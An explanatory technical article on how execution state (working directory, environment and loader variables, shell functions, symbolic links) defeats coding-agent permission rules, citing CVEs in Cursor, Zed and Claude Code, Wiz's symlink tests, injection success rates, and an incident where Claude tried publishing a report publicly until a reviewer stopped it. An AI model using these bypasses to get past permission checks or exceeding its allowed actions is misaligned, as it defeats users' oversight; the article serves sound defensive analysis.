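# Working directory, environment variables and links: how execution state defeats AI agent permission rules, and whether object capabilities help

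## What decides the effect of a command besides its text?

A coding agent is a language model joined to an ordinary program that carries out what the model proposes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness turns the model's text into edits, searches and shell commands. A shell is a program that reads lines of text and runs them as commands; on Linux it is usually Bash. Shell commands such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, account for much of what an agent can do. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven agents in that study, has no tool except the shell.

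A shell command can delete files or publish private code, so most agents have a command check, the part of the program that decides whether to run a proposed command, refuse it or ask a person. The check applies rules about command names and file paths. But a command's effect also depends on execution state, which is everything outside the command's text that affects the result, including the directory where it starts, the variables it inherits, and the links and configuration files it uses on the disk. The same command can therefore do different things on the same computer at different times.

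### Rules and the text they match

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a fairly typical set of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets a command run without prompting the user, and a set of these rules is an allow-list. A deny rule forbids a command. An ask rule makes the agent escalate, which means passing the command to a person for approval. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If one line joins several commands, each has to pass. A built-in group of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally runs without a prompt.

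These rules match the text of a command, not the program that eventually runs. Before matching, Claude Code splits up joined commands and removes certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit. As a result, Anthropic says, a deny or ask rule covers the way the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight production coding agents and found the same arrangement in all of them. The check parses the command string, applies its rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". On "allow", the agent passes the original string to a system shell. The check and the shell therefore interpret the string separately, and only the shell's interpretation affects the computer.

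### From the string to the effect

According to *Shell Operation*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, Bash next breaks the string into words and operators, and expands aliases in the same step. An alias is a short name that stands for longer text. For example, a user who defines `ll` as `ls -l` can type `ll` to get a detailed file listing. By default, Bash expands aliases only in interactive sessions, so they matter less for an agent that starts a new, non-interactive shell for every command.

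After parsing the words into commands, Bash expands them. It substitutes environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from the process that starts it. `HOME` holds the location of the user's home directory, so `ls $HOME` lists different files for different users. Bash also replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the list of matching names in the current directory. The resulting words may not appear in the string that was checked. Claude Code partly allows for this by asking for permission before running certain otherwise read-only commands that contain an unquoted pattern, since Bash could turn the pattern into an option that writes or deletes.

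Bash must then find the program. According to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, if the name has no slash, Bash first looks for a shell function, which is a named group of commands that the shell holds in memory. If there is none, Bash looks among its builtins, the commands that are part of the shell. If that fails too, it goes through the search path, an ordered list of directories in the variable `PATH`. On a computer with two versions of Python in two directories, `python` starts the version whose directory comes earlier in the list. Bash also saves the location of a program it has found, so an earlier search can affect which program runs later. If the name contains a slash, Bash skips the search.

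The program inherits a working directory from the shell and interprets any path that does not begin with a slash relative to that directory. For example, `notes.txt` refers to one file when the working directory is `/home/ana/garden` and another when it is `/home/ana/kitchen`. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the system resolves a path one component at a time. When it meets a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another path, it follows the link and continues from there, up to a limit of 40 links per path. Suppose `latest` is a link to the directory `report-2026`. A program that opens `latest/summary.txt` gets the 2026 summary, but if somebody repoints the link next year, the same path will open a different file. Even a path that begins with a slash depends on inherited state, because each process receives its root directory from its parent, and processes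 can have different roots.

Finally, the program may read further instructions from a project configuration file, which sets how a tool behaves in that project. For npm, the JavaScript package manager, this file is `package.json`, and its entry for tests contains the command that `npm test` will run. npm opens the file after Bash has finished interpreting the string, so even a command check that parsed Bash perfectly would not detect what that entry contains.

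A permission check can examine some of this state before a command runs, and Claude Code's does. It asks the user for approval when a command changes to a different directory and then runs git, the version-control program, even if both parts of the command only read, because git can execute hooks, small programs belonging to that directory's repository. It also asks when it cannot determine which directory an output file would be written to after such a change. For a path that passes through a symbolic link, an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the file the link leads to match it, while a deny rule applies if either matches. These checks cover particular kinds of state, and the rules for commands still match text.

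### The same command in two directories

Li writes the state in which a command string s runs as `σ = (W, F_ext, E)`, where W is the workspace (the project directory in which the agent works), F_ext is the state of the files outside it, and E is the inherited environment. The notation has no separate symbol for the working directory or for a running shell's aliases and functions, but they fit naturally in E. Eff(s, σ) is the effect of running s in σ without any confinement. Li records it as the processes that start, with their arguments, and the lasting changes to files in the observed locations. A policy sorts effects into permitted and prohibited ones, and a violation occurs when a check allows a string whose effect in the current state is prohibited.

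Suppose a repository has two directories, `calculator` and `website`. In `calculator`, the test entry of `package.json` runs a script that adds some numbers and prints whether the sums are right. In `website`, the test entry rebuilds the site, which replaces everything in the `build` folder, and then checks for broken links. Let s be `npm test`, σ₁ the state with `calculator` as the working directory, and σ₂ the state with `website` as the working directory.

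| State | Processes that start | Changes to files | Under a read-only policy that allows test scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ (`calculator`) | npm and the arithmetic script | none | permitted |
| σ₂ (`website`) | npm, the site generator and the link checker | new contents in `build` | prohibited |

A check that receives only s must give the same answer for both rows. Allowing the command is wrong in σ₂, denying it blocks legitimate work in σ₁, and asking leaves the decision to somebody else. A better parser would not help, because the string does not contain the information that separates the two cases. A check on s alone therefore cannot, in general, decide a question about Eff(s, σ).

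A check that sees only a command's text can still be safe if it allows only strings whose effects the policy permits in every state that could arise. Its usefulness depends on how many everyday commands it still allows, and its safety depends on which states its designer has ruled out. Li, for instance, assumes that inherited variables are trustworthy, as are programs and configuration outside the workspace, and treats only the text that the agent reads and the files in the workspace as hostile. Anyone who doubts that assumption on a particular machine has to account for more states and therefore allow fewer commands.

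The example is plausible. Anthropic's documentation uses `npm test` to show what an approval prompt looks like. One of the prompt's options is to stop asking about commands that begin with those words. Claude Code normally saves that choice as a rule for the whole git repository, including later sessions that start in its subdirectories. A developer who chooses that option while thinking of `calculator` also approves `npm test` in `website`, and the approval still applies if a colleague later changes either test entry.

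### Where altered state comes from

Some of the state exists before the agent does anything. According to GNU's description of the shell's execution environment, a shell can inherit a working directory, variables and functions from the process that starts it. An agent launched from a developer's terminal can therefore pass on whatever state that terminal has accumulated, including a search path that somebody edited years ago and forgot. Teams can share Claude Code's permission rules through version control, but the inherited state differs from one member's computer to another.

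Other changes happen during the session. GNU's *Bash Features* (2025) explains that `cd`, which changes the working directory, has to be built into the shell because it manipulates the shell itself; a separate program cannot alter the environment of the shell that launched it. How much carries over from one command to the next therefore depends on whether the agent keeps a shell open or restores its state. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Mini-SWE-Agent starts a new subshell for every call, and its prompt tells the model to write any change of directory or variable into the command that needs it. As a useful side effect, more of the state appears in the text, where a check or a person could read it. Changes to files still persist across shells, so an edit the agent made to `package.json` ten minutes ago can change what `npm test` does.

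A downloaded repository brings configuration files, scripts and symbolic links that strangers may have written, and it can also affect the agent's settings. Pi, another agent in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, loads a project's extensions and similar configuration only from locations that the user trusts, but it reads the project's instruction files regardless. Google's Gemini CLI has added a trust condition for loading a project's file of environment variables when no user is present. Once an agent loads such a file, part of W becomes part of E, so assuming that the environment is trustworthy also means assuming that the repository is.

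### Injection and accident

The author of a repository can influence the command s as well as the state σ. Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that steers a model into doing what the text's author wants, and Li lists repository files, build logs and issue trackers among the places where an agent may encounter it. An outsider who controls such text and some of the project's files can therefore influence both s and σ, and the resulting command may be one that the developer approves every day.

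Models differ in how often such text works on them. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With the agents' permission safeguards off, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic commissioned the comparison. The evaluator used its own browser integration, so the figures are weak evidence about shell commands. They do show that a model can be highly resistant to injection, but that someone writing a permission rule can't assume it will be.

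Accidents can happen without an attacker, though. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated reviewer stopped it. Claude chose a bad command in that case, but an agent can also cause an accident with exactly the command it intended if the execution state isn't what it expects. For example, it might change directory, lose track of the change over a long session, and later clear out a folder called `build` in the wrong project.

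### Why asking a person is not enough

Asking users to approve every command is a weak remedy because, in practice, they stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In the company's usage data, which fit this description, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the longer plans Claude proposed. The 97% alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the prompts were probably harmless.

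Anthropic gathered firmer evidence in an experiment that had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. It replaced one of the permission prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated reviewer as the alternative. Neither point explains much of the fall in refusals over a session.

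Those testers could at least see the danger in the text. When the danger lies in the execution state, even the most attentive reviewer can't see it in the command, and neither can the command check. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the words `npm test` and the description "Run the test suite", which would be equally accurate in `calculator` and in `website`. A prompt can be more informative if it reports what the system has found out about the state. Claude Code does this in one case. If it asks for approval of a write that would pass through a symbolic link to a place outside the working directories, the prompt names the path that the write would actually reach.

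## How can an approved command name run a different program?

A rule that allows `python` contains only a name, and the shell usually looks up the program for that name after the command check has finished. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* is a draft that GitHub's team extracted from the parser behind the permission checks in its Copilot development kit. It covers how to split a line into segments and extract the command name from each one. A parser can do both correctly without determining which program the shell will start.

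### Aliases and functions

A check that matches the first word of a command relies on that word naming a program, but in Bash it may be an alias. According to GNU's *Aliases*, the replacement text can be any valid shell input, so one word can stand for several commands. An alias can also have the same name as a real program. For example, some people make `ls` an alias for `ls -F`, which marks directories with a slash. A rule that allows `ls` then also allows `-F`, a harmless option that the rule's author didn't write.

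Functions matter more to agents than aliases do, because non-interactive shells use functions but normally ignore aliases. Bash looks for functions first, so a function called `ls` runs instead of the `ls` program. The zsh shell, the default on Macs, does the same, as DESY's *Command Execution* explains. Bash can also import functions from the environment when it starts, and the session's commands then don't show where those functions came from.

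Bash can run code even when it can't find a command. According to GNU, it passes the original command to a function reserved for failed lookups, if one is defined. Some Linux distributions use this function to suggest which package to install. A permission check therefore can't assume that an allowed name does nothing when no program matches it.

### The search path

A check that allows `python` works as intended only if the search path still leads to the program the user had in mind. The name may run a different program if the path's list of directories has changed since the approval.

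Most changes to that list are deliberate. Python developers often give a project a virtual environment, a directory with its own interpreter and libraries. Activating it puts one of its folders at the front of the search path. Suppose a developer approves `python` while working in `calculator`, which uses the system's copy, and later activates a virtual environment inside `website`. The same rule now covers the interpreter in `website`, where the agent can edit files. The developer wanted the new interpreter, but may not have considered that the agent could replace it.

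A program can also look up other programs by name, as when a build tool uses its inherited search path to find a compiler. Writing the build tool's full path in the command determines which build tool runs, but the search path still determines which compiler it starts.

### Variables that affect program loading

Even when a command name leads to the right file, some of the code that runs can come from other files. Most Linux programs use shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs can use. A separate program called the loader finds and loads them at startup. According to the Linux manual page *ld.so(8)*, the loader looks in directories recorded in the program, directories listed in an environment variable, a system-wide cache and some default directories. Another environment variable lists libraries to load before all the others, so that their functions can override the usual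 ones.

Developers use this kind of loading for good reasons, such as trying out a new build of a library without installing it. But it means that a program's file doesn't determine all the code it runs. A command can have the right name and path and still run code from a library that the permission check didn't cover. Statically linked programs contain their own copies of the libraries, so they don't depend on this kind of loading.

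### Variables that name a helper program

Some programs leave part of their work to another program that the user chooses. `git log` can send its output to a pager, which shows long text one screen at a time, and `git commit` can open an editor for the commit message. Environment variables can determine which pager and editor git runs. Allowing `git log` may therefore also allow git to start any pager set in the environment, even though the person who allowed it probably assumed that it only reads history. Git is designed to work this way, so there is no bug in git to fix.

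A variable can also choose a program indirectly. Many tools look for configuration files in the directory that `HOME` names, and such a file may name a helper or a script. Sudo is a Unix tool that runs a command as another user, usually the administrator. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, which documents sudo's rules, strongly discourages letting the caller's `HOME` through, because that may allow the caller to run unrestricted commands. This is a good reason not to judge a variable by whether its value looks like a program.

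### Two flaws in code editors

In 2026, two code editors with built-in agents were added to the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. Both editors' allow-lists failed because of environment variables, but in different ways.

According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), Cursor could run certain shell built-ins in an automatic mode even though they weren't on the allow-list and the user hadn't approved them. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent change or remove environment variables that influence trusted commands. The record, CVE-2026-22708, appeared on 14 January and lists version 2.3 as the fixed release but doesn't describe the fix.

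Both commands can look harmless. A shell built-in that changes an environment variable deletes nothing and sends no data, and the user already trusts the command that follows. However, the changed variable can persist after the built-in finishes. If the agent keeps that state between commands, approving one command can also change what later approved commands do, and a check that judges each command separately will miss this.

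The sources for this flaw disagree about its severity. The original record gives it 7.2 out of 10 and rates the attack as highly complex. OpenCVE (2026), which tracks changes to the record, shows a second score of 9.8, added in February, that rates the attack as simple. The scores use different versions of the scale, which explains some of the gap. They rate how bad an attack could be and are no evidence of how often anyone has tried it. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation.

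The second editor was Zed. Shell grammar allows a variable assignment before a command that applies to that command alone, for instance to print the date in another time zone. MITRE's *Zed* (2026) describes how such assignments, placed before an allowed command, could change the program's behaviour and so bypass Zed's permission system. The record, CVE-2026-44463, is dated 28 May, and by that date CISA knew of a proof of concept. It has a score of 8.6 and lists version 0.229.0 as the fixed release.

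Zed's flaw is easier to fix with a text check than Cursor's, because the assignment is part of the command text, whereas the text of Cursor's trusted command could be unchanged. MITRE classifies the Zed flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, which suggests listing the allowed inputs instead. Li, who found unguarded assignments among the causes of failure in production agents, took this approach in a replacement check called ShellPlan. It accepts assignments only for locale, time zone and display variables, and escalates the rest. Developers with legitimate reasons to set other variables this way will therefore get a prompt.

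### What Unix did for privileged programs

Unix has had this problem for decades. An executable file can carry a set-user-ID bit, which makes the program run with the rights of the file's owner instead of the caller's. The `passwd` program traditionally needs it, since ordinary users can't write to the password database. But the caller still supplies the environment, so without some protection, a user could start a program with the administrator's rights and choose which libraries it loads.

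Linux's loader protects against this with secure-execution mode. According to *ld.so(8)*, the loader in this mode ignores or limits certain variables and removes them from the environment, so the program doesn't see them. The manual lists 22 such variables. Some control libraries, and others affect temporary files, time zones or host name lookup. The loader's maintainers didn't identify every dangerous variable at the start. The loader began ignoring one debugging variable in version 2.3.4 of the GNU C library and a variable about the program's location in version 2.4, and it tightened the rules for another in version 2.13.

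The mode would seldom help an agent. It switches on when a program gains rights, typically because its effective identity differs from the caller's. It also switches on when an ordinary user's process runs a file that confers extra kernel privileges. (Linux calls these privileges "capabilities", but they are not object capabilities.) A coding agent normally runs `git` with the developer's identity and rights, so the kernel does not treat the inherited environment as hostile. A Linux security module, which enforces extra policies in the kernel, could switch the mode on anyway, but somebody would have to decide which of the agent's commands need it.

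Sudo has a more general solution, which is to run commands in a new, minimal environment by default. It sets basic variables, such as the user name, and passes on others only if the administrator's configuration permits them. If an administrator turns this off, sudo passes on every variable except those on a list of forbidden ones. Arch Linux advises against that because "it is not possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables". Sudo-rs, a newer implementation, doesn't let users turn off the minimal environment, according to Debian's *sudoers.5.man*.

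Even an apparently harmless variable on a short allow-list may need its value checked. The time zone variable, for example, can contain a file path, so sudo inspects it before passing it on and rejects any path outside the system's time zone directory.

When looking up programs, sudo can replace the caller's search path with a fixed one. This is meant to protect scripts that call programs by bare name without first setting a safe path. It is also convenient, because administrators' tools are often in directories that ordinary users don't search. The option is off by default in upstream sudo, and administrators can exempt a group of users from it.

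Sudo has a counterpart to the Zed case in a tag that lets the caller set environment variables on the command line, exempt from the usual restrictions. Arch Linux therefore recommends the tag only for trusted users. A rule that allows every command includes the tag automatically. That default is reasonable for an administrator but less so for an agent that reads files from untrusted sources.

Bash's restricted mode is closer to an agent's situation, because its purpose is to limit a user who gains no extra rights. According to the manual that CentOS distributes, users in this mode can't change directory, alter the search path or run a command whose name contains a slash, and the shell doesn't import functions from the environment. Debian's *RBASH* treats these limits as one component and advises administrators to also provide a search path with only a few verified commands, start the user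 in a directory where they can't write, and clear the variables that change how commands behave. It describes jails and containers, which confine processes through the operating system, as more secure. A coding agent could hardly work in restricted mode, since projects often keep their build scripts in the project folder and run them by path.

### A clean environment and a fresh shell

An agent could build a small environment for every command, as sudo does. If it starts from an empty set and adds only the variables it needs, this would keep out hostile loader and helper variables that come from the developer's terminal or an earlier command. Sudo's documentation warns against the alternative of removing known bad variables.

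A minimal environment would make software development considerably harder. Compilers, cloud tools and version managers take settings from variables, and many also need a particular search path. A fixed search path containing only system directories would make `python` predictable, but in `website` it would select the wrong interpreter. The tests might then fail, and the model could spend a long time finding out why. Sudo's users mostly run administrative commands, so its success with a minimal environment is only weak evidence that one would suit an agent.

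Cleaning drew complaints as early as August 2004, when Vas Dias (2004), in *$LD_LIBRARY_PATH omitted from environment of setuid/setgid programs run by non-owner user*, reported to Red Hat that programs with a set-user-ID or set-group-ID mark couldn't obtain the library variable. He filed it as a bug in the C library, and Red Hat's tracker shows the report closed as "not a bug" about an hour and a half later. The protection that withheld the variable was working as intended.

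Some harness designers remove environment variables for a different reason, to help keep secrets from leaking. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based largely on Joshi's own desktop agent, describes removing variables with secret-looking names from every command's environment. A tool that needs an access token must then receive it through an explicit approval. Removing these variables does little to control which program runs, because variables that specify a pager or a library are unlikely to have secret-looking names. Joshi also warns that settings imported from another tool can reintroduce a secret, so a harness has to clean each command's environment after merging every source.

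A less disruptive approach would be to record the environment once, when the developer starts the agent, and give every command a copy of that record. This would keep the developer's search path but exclude changes made during the session. It wouldn't help if the terminal's environment was already unsafe when the agent started. ShellPlan has a similar gap because Li designed it to pass on inherited variables so that its results match Bash's.

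Starting a fresh shell for each command, as Mini-SWE-Agent does, partly achieves the same thing. It discards the aliases, functions, remembered program locations and variables that earlier commands left in the shell, so a change to a variable is gone before a trusted program runs in the next command. This would stop the carry-over that makes flaws like Cursor's so hard to see. It can't help when the change and the trusted program are part of the same command, as with Zed's flaw, where the command itself included the assignment.

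Starting a fresh shell for each command means repeating setup. If `website` needs its virtual environment, the model has to activate it every time or call its interpreter by path, which makes commands longer and harder to approve by prefix. An agent that saves and restores the shell's state to avoid this repetition loses much of the protection. A fresh shell also inherits the environment of the agent that starts it, so any unsafe settings there carry over.

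Neither repair stops tools from reading configuration files. A clean environment still needs a `HOME` directory, and tools will read the configuration there as well as the project's. Joshi mentions a cluster management tool whose configuration names a program that the tool runs even when the user only asks to read something. An agent could point `HOME` at an empty directory, but then git wouldn't know the developer's name and package managers wouldn't find their login details.

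### Resolving the name and checking the file

A third repair is to look up the command name before approval. The agent finds that `python` currently means `/usr/bin/python3`, applies its rules to that path, shows it in any prompt, and then runs it. The agent has to run the path rather than the original name, because a shell would look the name up again and might use a different search path or find a function the agent didn't know about. Sudo's rules already refer to programs by full path, except for a couple of commands built into sudo itself.

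ShellPlan resolves each program itself and starts it without a shell, which rules out aliases and functions. It also requires the resolved file to be outside the workspace. This is a sensible defence against programs that arrive with a repository, but it excludes the interpreter in `website`'s virtual environment and the command-line tools that npm installs inside a project, which many JavaScript developers use all day. Approving full paths is also awkward for teams, because the same program may be in different places on different computers. A version manager may also put the version number in the path, so an upgrade invalidates the rule.

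Resolving a command's path does not change the loader and helper variables, and it covers only the first program. If `/usr/bin/npm` starts `node` by name, a second lookup takes place after the approval. Sudo can optionally intercept the programs that an approved command starts and check each one against the rules. Arch Linux notes that this can delay scripts that run many other programs. A test suite may be such a script, and its developer would need rules for every compiler and helper it uses, or would face repeated prompts about unfamiliar programs.

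Finally, the check can cover the file's contents. A sudo rule may include a digest, a short value computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. Sudo then accepts the command only if the digest matches. This detects a replaced program even when its path is the same. However, every legitimate update also changes the digest, so the rule has to be updated each time. On a developer's computer, where package managers update tools often, people would soon approve new digests as casually as they approve other prompts. A later section considers how far identification by content can go.

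Someone with write access could also change the file after sudo computes its digest but before the program starts, which is called a check-to-use race. Where the operating system supports it, sudo reduces this risk by running the program through a file descriptor, a reference to the file it has already opened. If someone puts a different file at the same path, sudo still runs the one it checked, but this doesn't help if someone rewrites the contents of the open file. Using a descriptor can also cause problems for scripts, because they receive the descriptor's path instead of their own name, which some scripts use to find neighbouring files. Object-capability interfaces go much further in passing references instead of names.

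A digest covers one file, though, and an interpreter's behaviour depends mostly on other files. `python` has the same digest whether it runs the arithmetic script in `calculator` or a script that a stranger added this morning. Joshi found the same gap in the approval of hooks, which are small programs that a harness runs at set moments. A harness can bind the user's approval to a digest of the hook configuration, but if the configuration only names a script, someone can edit the script without changing the digest. He lists this as an open problem. Including the script in the digest would detect that edit, but a developer still working on the script would have to approve it again after every change.

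## Why do rules written as paths miss the file that is opened?

Permission rules also name files. A developer might forbid an agent to read `/home/ana/website/secrets.env`, or allow it to edit anything under `/home/ana/website`. The system has to look up even a full path, just as it looks up a command name such as `python`. The file it finds depends on the links on the disk at that moment and, if the path is relative, on the working directory.

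### How the system follows a path

Ana runs two websites with the same design, so she keeps the design files in a shared directory. In `website`, a symbolic link called `theme` points to `/home/ana/shared/theme-2026`. An agent working in `website` opens `theme/../logo.png`, where `..` means the parent directory. The path has no leading slash, so the system starts from the working directory, `website`, and follows the components in order.

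| Component | Where the system is afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `/home/ana/website` |
| `theme` | `/home/ana/shared/theme-2026` |
| `..` | `/home/ana/shared` |
| `logo.png` | the file `/home/ana/shared/logo.png` |

A check that works on the text of the path might cancel `theme/..`, since entering a directory and leaving it again seems to change nothing. That would give `/home/ana/website/logo.png`, which is the wrong file. On Windows, cancelling can give the right file. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), a post on the Go programming language blog, explains that Unix follows a link that comes before `..`, whereas Windows skips the cancelled directory even if it doesn't exist.

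Mounts can also change which file a path leads to. According to *path_resolution(7)*, mounting another file system on a directory makes that directory's path lead to the new contents instead of the old ones. A process can have its own private set of mounts, so two programs can open the same absolute path at the same time and get different files. When a path ends in a link, some operations act on the link itself and others on the file it leads to.

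A file can also have several names without any symbolic link. A hard link is an additional directory entry for the same file, equal to the original. If `budget.txt` and `plans/2026.txt` are hard links to one file, neither redirects to the other, so resolving either path returns that path unchanged. In *Novell releases AppArmor*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, etbe (2006) points out that ordinary Unix permissions avoid this difficulty because they belong to the file and stay with it when somebody renames it.

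Let r(p, σ) be the file that path p leads to in execution state σ. A developer who writes a deny rule for p₀ wants the agent to refuse every request q for which r(q, σ) = r(p₀, σ). A text comparison only tests whether q = p₀, so it misses any other path to the same file, whether through a parent reference, a symbolic link, a hard link or a different starting directory. Allow rules have the opposite problem, because one path can lead to different files in different states. Making every path absolute removes the dependence on the working directory but not on links.

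### Two flaws in Claude Code's deny rules

Claude Code has had this problem twice. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes CVE-2025-59829, published on 3 October 2025. Claude Code didn't take symbolic links into account when it checked deny rules, so it could still access a file the user had denied if it could use a link to that file. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120.

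Four months later, MITRE published *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-25724. Before version 2.1.7, Claude Code didn't strictly enforce deny rules when it accessed files through symbolic links, so it could read a file the user had explicitly put off limits.

MITRE lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including versions with the earlier fix. Either the first fix missed some way of reaching a file or a later change reopened the gap, and the advisories don't show which. Both explanations suggest the same design weakness. A coding agent may have separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and if each handles links in its own code, the developers have to get every one right and keep it right. If all the tools opened files through a single function, there would be fewer places for the mistake to return.

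Outside researchers reported both flaws through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security bugs. Two reports about one heavily examined product are weak evidence of whether its competitors handle links better or worse.

Both advisories rate the flaw at 2.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) rates the flaw in the second advisory at 7.5, using an older version of the scale. GitLab's score also treats the possible loss of confidentiality as high, while MITRE's treats it as low and assumes that certain conditions must already hold. People usually write deny rules for files that contain secrets, so GitLab's rating of that loss seems closer to what a user would experience, but the flaw only matters if a suitable link exists. CISA listed no exploitation on the day MITRE published the record.

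Claude Code now checks deny rules against both the requested path and the link's target, which errs on the side of refusing.

### Prompts that named the wrong file

A path can mislead people as well as programs. *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, reports tests of six coding assistants. The researchers prepared a repository containing a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary project file but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. All six assistants followed the link and wrote to the file outside the project.

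| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | an undo button, after the write | fixed (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | a prompt with the link's name | rejected the report |
| Cursor | a proposed edit under the link's name | fixed (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | a prompt with the link's name | fixed |
| Augment | no request for approval | acknowledged, no fix yet |
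| Windsurf | accept and reject buttons, after the write | acknowledged, no fix yet |

Wiz recommends resolving links before showing a prompt, explicitly warning the user when the real target is outside the project, and never writing before the user approves. A better prompt would have helped with Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, but not with the other three assistants in the table, which wrote to the file before asking or without asking at all.

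In Claude Code's case, the model had already identified the real target in its reasoning, but the permission prompt showed only the link's name because the harness had built the prompt from the requested path. This is a reason for the harness to look up the target itself, since it can't rely on the model to notice a link or mention it.

Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. A user must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts there, and in Wiz's test the user had also approved the edit. Anthropic's position has some merit, because developers routinely run a project's tests and build scripts, and a malicious project could do damage that way without any link. But Wiz has the stronger argument about the prompt. Someone who approves an edit to a file in the project has not agreed to an edit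 of a different file, even if they trust the directory, and the user could not tell from the prompt that a different file would be changed.

The two companies' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. Anthropic said on 7 July that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. Wiz lists a later release of Claude Code, version 2.1.42, and doesn't explain why its testers saw no warning. It confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user before a write to a sensitive file.

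Wiz showed that the behaviour was possible in each product but didn't measure how often it would happen. Wiz sells software that detects such attacks, and SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* describes Wiz as owned by Google, which makes one of the products tested. These interests give little reason to doubt the basic finding, because Amazon, Cursor and Google all changed their products in response.

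### Why resolving the path first leaves a gap

A check that resolves the path examines r(q, σ). The system opens the file a little later, when the state may have become σ′, and it opens r(q, σ′). If somebody has repointed a link in between, the program gets a different file from the one the check approved. This check-to-use race can happen without an attacker. For example, Ana might switch her shared design to `theme-2027` in one window after an agent in another has resolved the path to the 2026 version but before it opens the file to edit it.

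Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, explain that such a flaw is exploitable only if two conditions hold. The programming condition is that the program performs two operations, the second of which relies on the result of the first. The environmental condition is that somebody untrusted can change what the name refers to between the two operations.

They express the environmental condition as a Boolean function. Let w(I, o) be true if an untrusted user can alter what o refers to during the interval I. For a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

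w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One component that an untrusted user can change is enough to make the whole path unreliable. If a component is a symbolic link, the components of the path it contains count as well. To judge `website/theme/logo.png`, a check therefore has to consider who can change `website` and also who can change `/home/ana/shared`.

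On Unix, Bishop and Dilger test this by checking each component's owner and write permissions. The test works when the untrusted party is a different user of the same computer, as in the systems they studied, but it works badly for a coding agent because the agent's commands normally run as the developer. Every directory in the project would pass, even though a script from an untrusted repository could change any of them.

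The programming condition is easier to remove. The system looks up a path each time a program uses it, whereas a file descriptor stays bound to the file that the process opened. If a program checks and uses a file through the same descriptor, as sudo can, it avoids the race over the name.

Bishop and Dilger tested a prototype analysis tool on sendmail, a widely used mail program with a history of security flaws. The tool reported 24 pairs of operations that might meet the programming condition, and manual review confirmed 5. One was a previously unknown flaw that could let a user change the permissions of another user's file. Sendmail's maintainer fixed it by using a call that takes a descriptor instead of a name. The prototype only matched patterns in the source code, so its 19 false alarms are weak evidence of how a more careful tool would perform. But Bishop and Dilger show that no general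 procedure can find all such flaws in all programs. They also note that an analyser can't always tell whether two paths refer to the same file without knowing the working directory.

### What earlier sandbox builders found

When a command check resolves a path in its own process, the operating system resolves the path again later. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described what happened when he and his colleagues built a security tool, Janus, this way. Janus intercepted system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. When a program asked to open a file, Janus paused the program, compared the path with a policy, and then allowed or blocked the request.

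At first Janus resolved paths outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and got some of them wrong. The monitored program could have a different root directory from Janus, and the meaning of some Linux paths depends on which process looks them up. The developers eventually had the kernel's code resolve each path in the context of the monitored program, which removed several hundred lines from their policy engine. Garfinkel concluded that a security tool should avoid duplicating what the operating system already does.

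Race conditions remained even when paths were resolved correctly. He describes three. In the first, a link changes after the check. In the second, a directory moves, so a parent reference (`..`) leads somewhere else. In the third, two threads of the same program share a working directory and one of them changes it. Reviewers who concentrate on links can easily miss the last two.

Janus's designers then considered forbidding the troublesome operations. Stopping programs from creating links to restricted files left existing links in place. Banning the creation or renaming of any link was still inadequate, because moving a directory can change where a relative link leads. The operating system's option to refuse a link at the end of a path ignored links earlier in the path. Garfinkel's safer method was to open a path one component at a time, checking each step from a directory that other processes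 couldn't swap. Ordinary programs don't open files that way, so either Janus would have had to force them to, or a trusted helper would have had to open files for them.

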